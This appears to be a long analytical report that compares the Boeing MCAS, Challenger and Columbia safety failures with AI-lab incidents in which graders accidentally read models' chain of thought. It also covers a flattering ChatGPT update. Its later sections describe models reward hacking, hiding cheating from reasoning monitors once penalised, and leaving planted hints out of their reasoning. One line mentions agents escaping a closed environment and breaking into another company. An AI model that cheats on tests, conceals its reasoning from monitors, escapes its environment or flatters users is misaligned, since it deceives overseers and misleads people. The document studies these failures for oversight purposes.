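Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. The first version activated only in rare high-speed turns, when the aircraft had both a steep angle to the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. Boeing removed the g-force condition, which meant that a single faulty sensor could activate the software. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees,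 about four times as much, and the software could act again each time the pilot corrected it.

The engineers and test pilots who made the change knew about it, but many of the people who had to judge its safety did not. Dominic Gates reported in The Seattle Times's *Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (2019) that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still used the figure of 0.6 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through disconnected groups. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have asked for a closer examination if they had known the details. An AI lab's form for grader changes could fail in the same way if an engineer filled it in correctly and somebody later gave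 the grader more to read without updating the form.

Some people at Boeing recognised parts of the danger. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House transportation committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the system was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. Boeing did not redesign the system in response to either concern.

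The committee also found that Boeing had a strong commercial motive to conceal MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he messaged a colleague that he had "unknowingly" lied to the regulators. A jury later acquitted him of fraud, but Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. The case therefore began partly as a failure of understanding, which Boeing already had a commercial reason not to correct.

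Boeing addressed the known fault in MCAS by changing the software to compare two sensors and to act only once for each event. A US law of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and about later changes to them. It is less clear whether people inside Boeing now share information better. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA still found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety.

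### Challenger and the demand for a number

Some engineers easily recognised the danger to the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke up after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. During a launch a year earlier, after unusually cold weather, gas had got past the first ring. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had found the grease behind that ring burnt black. He suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to seal in time.

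NASA ran the shuttle programme in levels, with contractors such as Thiokol at Level IV, project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at Level III, and the programme's senior managers at Levels II and I. The day before Challenger's launch, when forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C), Thiokol's engineers asked for a conference call with Marshall. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later showed that two Marshall managers had understood the first call differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and advised telling Level II, while his superior on the project, Stanley Reinartz, heard questions that needed looking into.

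On a second call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown. Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone else pointed out that a flight with seals at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring. Boisjoly answered that there had been far less soot on that flight and that it was not as black. He had inspected the hardware himself, but the managers in Alabama and Florida could judge only from faxed charts and his description.

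Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He also thought the second ring would hold if the first did not. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Thiokol's staff then muted the line for half an hour. Boisjoly showed his managers the photographs, and his colleague Arnie Thompson sketched the joint for them, until both saw that they were not persuading the managers. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, and nobody spoke when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed.

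Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that a rocket was ready to fly. That night its staff were trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, got Boisjoly to agree that such a proof was impossible, since most of the seals held even on the flight that failed. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The vice president who had asked Lund to change hats denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much.

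Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take the concern about the seals up to Level II. At about 11.30 that night, he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the seals, which he regarded as a Level III matter that had been resolved at that level. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director all said they had not known about Thiokol's objections.

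People failed to escalate the problem or act on it that night, which pressure and lack of authority explain better than ignorance does. But Marshall's managers had a technical argument for thinking the joint would hold, and Thiokol's evidence was inconclusive, so the managers did not simply ignore a danger they understood.

#### How damaged seals became acceptable

The engineers and their managers had been approving flights with damaged seals for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a sociologist's history first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and they come to regard the departure as normal and use it as the starting point for their next decision.

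Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) describe how this looked to the engineers at the time. Hot gas first eroded a seal on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and the engineers traced the cause to a flaw in the putty that shielded the seal. Nine flights without trouble followed. When damage appeared again, it was in different joints and at different places around the ring, so it seemed random. The engineers studied each instance and usually had an explanation. Until 1985, none of the erosion was deeper than on the second flight.

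Vaughan's *System Effects* describes three kinds of warning signs. Mixed signals came when a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Weak signals came from events so unusual that nobody expected them to recur, such as the cold of January 1985. Routine signals came so often that they seemed to show the machine was working as predicted.

Vaughan and the commission differ on why senior managers did not intervene. The commission stressed that information did not reach them. Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals in July 1985, then waived it six times in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing. The booster project did not class erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought it to Aldrich's office. Vaughan argues that the seal problem was widely known, but that people higher up depended on the project's engineers to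 tell them how serious it was. She calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid the danger without anyone intending it. If she is right, copying more people on the messages would not have helped much, because they would have received the project's reassurance along with its data.

#### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who studies the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right theory and presented it badly. None of their 13 charts plotted damage to the seals against temperature. Tufte drew that graph, including the flights with no damage, and it shows the worst damage at the lowest temperature. He wrote that nobody would have dared to launch if NASA had seen it. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* makes the same argument, with an imagined account of the graph removing all doubt as it passed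 from manager to manager.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart. The engineers had calculated seal temperatures for only two of the shuttle flights, at 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had requested data that included launch temperatures, but he received none of it. Robison and colleagues also accuse Tufte of confusing air temperature with seal temperature, which were 64°F and 53°F on the January 1985 flight. He also plotted damage of all kinds, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in the first place. In a bench test of this, Thompson pressed a ring between two plates and then moved the plates apart. The ring kept contact at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and lost it for more than ten minutes at 50°F. However, four test rockets fired on the ground with seals at 47°F to 50°F had not leaked.

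Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about missing data is strong. Tufte's complaint is still partly fair, since the engineers could have put the facts they had on a single page, and Robison and colleagues concede that the presentation had flaws. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) suggests what complete data could have provided. It used the earlier flights to estimate a chance of at least 13% that the seals would fail catastrophically at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F. Marshall wanted that kind of number. It might have changed Mulloy's or Lund's mind, but someone would have had to send it to Aldrich and Moore for it to persuade them.

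### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years after losing Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to a problem it had come to accept. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and pieces broke off during launch. The original design rules allowed no such debris, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Yet shuttles returned with an average of 143 small craters in their tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance job between flights. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers declined for the first time to classify foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly. They also gave the team studying the loss a deadline that fell after the next launch.

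They were also short of time. NASA headquarters wanted a section of the International Space Station launched by 19 February 2004, and had sent employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's mission, later described the reasoning for flying after the October strike as "lousy". She had not questioned it when colleagues presented it at a meeting she attended.

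Foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003. Engineers who reviewed the launch film noticed it the next day. They had never seen such a large piece strike so late in the ascent, and they asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which the military could have taken.

Meanwhile Boeing's analysts estimated the damage using a model called Crater. One of their estimates of the foam's size was 20 by 16 by 6 inches, or 1,920 cubic inches. Engineers had calibrated Crater on pieces of about 3 cubic inches, so this one was about 640 times as large. In those tests the model had predicted more damage than occurred, which gave it a reputation for overestimating damage. When it predicted that the foam could go right through the tile, the analysts discounted the result. But the tests were not evidence that the model would also overestimate the damage from a piece so much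 larger.

The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but did not consult the more experienced engineers in California who had previously done this work. Boeing had recently moved the work to Texas, without much of the tacit knowledge of when to distrust the model. Vaughan notes that NASA had not kept track of the staff lost in the move, and that this weakened the analysis.

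#### Requests without an owner

Engineers and managers made three separate requests for photographs, and the board counted at least eight missed opportunities to learn about the damage. Under NASA's procedures, the group analysing the strike, the Debris Assessment Team, should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a place under the shuttle programme's managers. Nobody gave it that status, which left it in what the board called "a kind of organizational limbo".

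The requests went through informal channels. When Ham heard that someone was asking the military for photographs, she tried to find out who had a formal requirement for them. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and the managers she did ask knew of no requirement, so she had the request withdrawn. The team took this as a refusal. Managers expected the team to show that the photographs were necessary, which it could not do without having them. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the team, drafted an email describing the decision as "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

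The team presented its results on slides. In the title of one, it wrote that the test data indicated "conservatism", and it put the comparison between 1,920 cubic inches and 3 at the very bottom, in small type. The board judged that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. It also criticised NASA more generally for using slides in place of technical papers. The board's report included an analysis of this slide by Tufte, which was better supported than his analysis of Challenger because this time the crucial number was on the page. The slide was a poor boundary object because managers found reassurance in it where the engineers who made it could find uncertainty.

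Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Some managers had assumed that they could have done nothing even if they had known of the damage, but the board later worked out a rescue that might have succeeded.

In the Columbia accident, people lacked both understanding and authority, and each problem made the other worse. Managers misjudged how much damage foam could do, and analysts misjudged what they could learn from Crater. The engineers who wanted pictures knew they needed more information, but had no authority to get them. The schedule gave managers a reason to accept the answers they had. Ham's questions about the strike were mostly about whether it would delay the next flight.

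### Independent authority and its results

After Challenger, the presidential commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left each of its centres with its own safety organisation, paid for by the activities it was supposed to check. Budget cuts then shrank the safety staff again. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that it did not find safety specialists deeply engaged at any level of shuttle management.

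The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers with the final say on technical requirements and any waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. NASA had heard that a recommendation was coming and had already started an engineering and safety centre, which could review problems but did not have this authority, so NASA had to set up the authority separately. Vaughan reports that some employees objected that it did not fit their idea of who should be accountable for what. In the form NASA later adopted, engineers and safety staff not funded by the project can take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

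In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Escalation worked as it had not in 1986, because Griffin knew that his own experts objected, and why, when he accepted the risk.

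The safety record can't show whether the new arrangement made flights safer. NASA had lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights, and it flew 22 more before retiring the fleet, all without a loss. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been

(111/113)²² ≈ 0.68

so a clean record was likely even if nothing had improved. The much-criticised reforms after Challenger have slightly better numbers behind them. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights and then flew 87 safely. At a constant risk of 1 in 25, the chance of that is (24/25)⁸⁷, or about 3%. The estimate of 1 in 25 rests on a single accident, and the redesigned booster joint may deserve all the credit, but it supports Vaughan's warning that people overlook the mistakes a reform prevented once another accident has happened.

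Training staff on past accidents is a cheaper remedy. According to a Department of Energy briefing on the Columbia report, the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme had trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of Challenger, while NASA had no similar programme for its own staff. Nobody has shown how many accidents such courses prevent.

### Hindsight and the warnings that came to nothing

Investigators know in hindsight which signal mattered. Boisjoly's black grease stands out now, but in 1985 it was one problem among many on a vehicle that had anomalies on every flight. Witnesses have hindsight too. Challenger's launch director told the commission that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known about the 53°F limit. He may have been right, but he said this knowing that seven people had died.

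Inquiries also tend to concentrate on the last people who could have prevented the accident. The Columbia board criticised other investigations for this, in a passage reprinted in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, and tried to avoid doing the same by going back through decades of budgets and decisions. But investigators who search more widely after an accident will usually find tight schedules, unclear reporting lines and engineers who feel ignored, because almost any large organisation has them. To learn whether these conditions cause accidents, investigators would have to know how common they are in organisations that have not had accidents.

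Investigators also don't count the warnings that turned out to be unfounded. Suppose that engineers on a large project raise 200 serious concerns in ten years, and that 4 of them are about faults that would destroy the vehicle. If any of those 4 faults caused an accident, investigators would find a clear warning that managers should have heeded. But only 2% of the warnings were of this kind, and managers who delayed a launch for every warning would have done so unnecessarily 196 times. Delaying every time would still be worthwhile if an accident did more than 50 times as much harm as a delay (1/0.02 = 50). The loss of a shuttle and its crew surely does, but a less serious failure may not.

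A manager who understood the warnings better could rule out some of the empty ones without dismissing any real ones. If 20% of the remaining warnings were real, a delay would be worthwhile whenever an accident cost more than five times as much as the delay. A manager who can't tell real warnings from empty ones has to rely on other signs, such as how confident the speaker is or whether they have a number to support the warning, which Boisjoly did not.

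## Incident reports on graders that saw a model's reasoning

AI labs have made the invented engineer's mistake several times, mostly by accident. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that some of their graders had read models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. The evidence comes from the companies and a few outside reviewers, because no commission demanded documents or testimony as the shuttle inquiries did. The cases are easy to compare because the hazard was the same each time and people discovered it in different ways.

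### Why many researchers want reasoning left ungraded

Many alignment researchers want labs not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its chain of thought. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a model cheated by ending tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The researchers then penalised a different model during training for what it wrote in its reasoning. That model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

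Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to code that passes the tests, and subtracts a penalty if the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time and cheating attempts always pass. The average scores are then:

| Kind of attempt | No penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
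| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no penalty, training favours cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it. The larger penalty makes open cheating score lower than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest. If the model ever cheats without mentioning it, training will reinforce those attempts.

An AI grader that can see a model's reasoning may mark an attempt down for a plan to edit the tests, even if the grader is supposed to judge only the finished work and nobody intended the penalty.

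A lab that follows the rule gives up a method that does reduce some cheating. The reasoning the rule protects is also incomplete. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed an answer to match a hint that Anthropic had planted, the hint appeared in its reasoning only about one time in four, Naru News reports. More encouragingly, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, found that models have trouble controlling what they write in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things from a monitor.

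### Many teams, each with its own graders

The rule against showing graders a model's reasoning is easy to break because many teams build training tasks, and each decides what its grader reads. If the lab's software sends graders the whole transcript, every team has to remember to remove the reasoning first. When a team forgets, the grader still returns scores and the model still improves, so nothing looks wrong.

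Suppose that 40 teams build tasks and that each has a 2% chance of making this mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

so a lab whose teams are each 98% reliable is more likely than not to break the rule somewhere.

### METR's question about Claude Opus 4

The first disclosure came from a misunderstanding about what training had done. In August 2025, Anthropic completed the main draft of its pilot sabotage risk report, which argued that its model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. Part of the argument was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic gave the draft to its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

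METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR next sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its own assessment would depend, and asked whether the company could confirm each one and why. One assumption was that nobody had directly optimised the reasoning to be legible or to win human approval. Another was that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, reward hacking or other misbehaviour. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew better a chance to object.

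Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. METR asked for more detail on this and four other topics. Anthropic then investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

In the published version, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It added that its staff had misunderstood one another about this, which "became clear only in response to questions from METR". The company had no strict policy against such training pressure at the time, but it had moved away from the practice in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It credited METR with speeding up some of the changes.

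Neither organisation has published the checklist answers, so outsiders can't tell who misunderstood whom. The cause may have been a difference in meaning of the kind Carlile describes. An engineer asked about "training pressure" might think only of graders told to score the reasoning, while an alignment researcher would count any reward that depended on it. Or the people who answered may not have known what another team had done.

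The internal reviewers could read the whole draft, including the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, yet the misunderstanding went uncorrected until METR asked. A reviewer checking whether an argument holds together can easily accept its premises. METR may have had an advantage because it had written this premise down as a separate statement that somebody had to confirm.

METR also tried interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of its review it had managed to interview only one and noticed no substantial inconsistencies; the request for details had exposed the problem.

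Despite the discovery, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not very capable, but it thought Anthropic had been too confident about how much the reasoning would reveal. A model might learn through training to leave its goals out of its reasoning without having to think about it. Anthropic had pointed out that the reward hacks it caught in the code and the mentions of reward hacking it caught in the reasoning fell at the same rate during training. METR replied that nobody knew what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its hacks. Anthropic did have some other evidence for its view. It had tested whether models could carry out a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one, and found that Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the secret task when it reasoned in writing.

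Poor understanding explains this case better than weak will does. Anthropic had invited the questions, and once it had the right answer, it changed both the report and its training. But it had no firm rule when it trained Opus 4, so an engineer who fully understood the hazard might have had no clear basis for objecting.

### Technical errors in later Claude models

By April 2026, Anthropic could say that it did not train against its models' reasoning, with two exceptions. In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, it disclosed that it had used a program with access to the reasoning to filter some examples for the model to imitate. The more serious exception was a technical error that gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a task. The error affected only three areas: operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a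 small set of science and mathematics tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic had already found and fixed a separate error in Opus 4.6, which exposed far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. It then trained another model with a much larger instance of the same problem in place.

Before Anthropic uses a training environment, it checks for reward hacks and for tasks whose instructions don't match what the grader rewards. It found and fixed many problems this way. But a grader that scored the right result and also happened to read the model's reasoning might well pass such a check, since nothing would be wrong with the task itself.

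More cases emerged in August with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its estimates of how many of the episodes used in training had exposed reasoning:

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

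The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8% in April. The August estimates count only episodes that Anthropic later trained on, which may explain some of the difference. These estimates are also lower bounds. Anthropic said it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the leak, but then found more. Webull reported that new controls were meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

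Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic after the April disclosure. They thought the exposure was unlikely to be dangerous in models of that ability. They were more worried that Anthropic could not make its training follow its own plan, particularly as labs hand more of the work to AI systems that people check less closely.

They also guessed at the cause, and labelled the guess wild speculation. They suggested that many groups were writing environments in parallel, any of them could expose the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for making sure that none did. Anthropic has not confirmed this. If the guess is right, the problem resembles the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents, where nobody was responsible for checking the whole program.

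The Redwood researchers suggested that someone could have caught the error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 is more than 99.9% (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰). At the 0.2% estimated for Opus 4.6, the chance is only about 18%, and at 0.1% a reader would need about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance. The reader would also have to know that graders should not receive reasoning, and the Redwood researchers acknowledged that this might have been part of the difficulty.

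### OpenAI's scan and Redwood's review of it

OpenAI had a policy against directly grading reasoning, based on its own experiments, but accidentally broke it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini, and GPT-5.4 mini. The error did not affect GPT-5.5. OpenAI found it with a new automated system that searched earlier training runs for this kind of mistake.

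OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability (how well an observer can work out what a model is doing), though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It gave Redwood Research an early draft of the disclosure, and Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines the evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. Graders that could see the reasoning gave similar scores to graders that could not, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

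Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about rare events. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts the model mentioned a wish for power, and that the grader marked down only those. This would involve

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 attempts in every million. (Redwood's own figure is ten times as high, apparently through a slip in the multiplication.) Such a small influence would not show up in a comparison of average scores, but over a very large training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the subject.

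OpenAI's comparison could not exclude an influence of this size. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. Those two might themselves disagree in 3% of cases, so a 1% effect from reading the reasoning could go unnoticed. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, a grader that changed its verdict 1% of the time in 1.5% of attempts would have affected the equivalent of

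0.01 × 0.015 × 10¹³ = 1.5 billion tokens

which may be more training than in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability decays. OpenAI had run experiments of its own, nearly all with more affected samples than the released models, and found that various properties of the reasoning did not change. Redwood thought this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, but rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently.

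Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed talk of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3%. Even then, Redwood expected the model's reasoning to show if it was trying to do something damaging. Researchers would mainly have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals.

The first draft left out facts that Redwood needed, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood still had to take some claims on trust. For instance, OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons.

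### Whether the exposure did any harm

The criticism of Anthropic is weaker for affected tasks graded by simple programs, where the reasoning may have been irrelevant. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand, so training can't reward tidy reasoning that doesn't affect the score. But Anthropic disclosed that in some cases the reasoning had also reached preference models, which are AI models trained to judge which responses people would prefer. Such a model could easily mark down a stated plan to cheat.

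In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasoned. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed from the secret-task test that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, but saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. This is a blogger's paraphrase, so it deserves some caution, but it is evidence against the view that the reasoning never affected the score.

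Another reply is that Anthropic's argument that the models were safe had not relied much on their reasoning. Anthropic wrote in April that it had little confidence that any leading model would fully report its reasoning. It relied on a weaker claim, that a model can't do long, step-by-step thinking without some of it appearing in the text. To test for hidden codes, it replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well.

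Redwood's researchers accepted this reply and did not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. The reply applies less well to the 2025 report, since all three sabotage tests that Anthropic used for Opus 4 involved monitoring the model's reasoning in some form. It would also help OpenAI less, because OpenAI makes monitorability a core part of its safety cases and has relied on the chain of thought to provide it, as its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains.

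### Translators, outside questions and automatic checks

METR's questions worked for Opus 4 because people inside Anthropic could find the answer once they looked. As in the experiments on hidden profiles, the group had the facts but had not put them together. The same questions would have been much less effective at catching the later errors, because until someone found the faulty code, Anthropic's staff could have said in good faith that no grader had penalised Mythos Preview's reasoning.

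An outside reviewer also depends on the access a company grants. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's staff worked only from the August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing, and METR expected different terms in future. A review like this can test an argument but gives reviewers little chance to discover that a premise is false.

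An automatic check can find a mistake that nobody knows about. OpenAI has not had to teach every engineer why graders should not read reasoning in order to find the graders that did. Redwood's researchers described another version, which is to take a random attempt, change only the reasoning, and see whether the score changes:

Δ = R(task, original reasoning, answer) − R(task, altered reasoning, answer)

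Here R is the score. If Δ is not zero, the grader is responding to the reasoning. AI graders' scores vary slightly from run to run, so the lab would have to repeat the test and look for differences larger than this noise. Even then, it could still miss a very weak influence. The researchers guessed that it would take a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most faulty environments before training.

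In the example of 40 teams, suppose better training for engineers cut each team's chance of a mistake from 2% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one mistake would fall from 55% to about 18%. An automatic check that caught 95% of mistakes would reduce the chance of an uncaught mistake to about 4% without anyone learning anything new. For a known hazard that a program can recognise, the check is the better choice.

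It is harder to judge from these incidents how much it helps to have people who understand both training and alignment, because it is unclear from the published accounts whether the engineers who wrote the faulty code had heard of the rule. If they had, and simply made a mistake, more explanation would not have helped. OpenAI's experience shows at least that a company can understand the hazard well enough to publish research on it and still fail to prevent it in its own training runs.

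But neither of the other remedies could have existed without someone who understood both subjects. METR's staff knew enough about training to ask whether the reasoning had received negative reward, and someone at OpenAI knew that exposed reasoning was worth searching for. Such people are also needed for problems that no scan covers yet. A model can learn to tidy its reasoning when graders reward only tidy answers, and it can pick up the habit from examples that an earlier model wrote. Redwood Research thought that either might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warned against focusing too much on the grading. In November 2026, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over its reasoning, and that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down. For these reasons, it expects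 more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, even in a lab where graders never read the reasoning.

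## Incident reports on warnings at OpenAI, missed and heeded

Nobody noticed the graders that read models' reasoning until someone looked for them. In two other cases, people at OpenAI noticed something wrong early, but the company carried on. Expert testers had doubts about a ChatGPT update before OpenAI released it in April 2025. In late May 2026, an internal team saw AI agents reaching the internet from a closed environment, about six weeks before agents broke into another company. But several times in 2026, OpenAI did stop work because of warnings, so the warnings people acted on can be compared with those they didn't.

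### A flattering update to ChatGPT

The 2025 update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small changes separately, then combine them into an update. One change in the 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked useful alone had together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery.

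OpenAI ran automated tests on the update and then an A/B test, in which it looked at the ratings and habits of a small number of users who tried it. Experienced model designers also talked to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some designers said it felt slightly off, but some were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but it did not require updates to pass a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

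OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the matter, put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week.

The designers relied on tacit knowledge. They knew OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, well enough to sense a departure from it before they could name the fault. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position when someone asked him to quantify his concern about Challenger's seals. OpenAI's managers already had numbers that supported a launch. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

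The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test measured users' approval, which was one of the things OpenAI had trained the update to win. A model that has learned to flatter people should do well on such a test, so a good result is almost no evidence that the model doesn't flatter.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of updates are too flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 15% of the rest. When testers do feel uneasy, the chance that the update is too flattering is

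(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15) ≈ 0.31

If users like 90% of updates, whether flattering or not, a good A/B test result leaves the chance that an update is flattering at 31%. But a manager who wrongly believes that users would like only 30% of flattering updates will think the chance has dropped to about 13%, and will be more willing to launch it.

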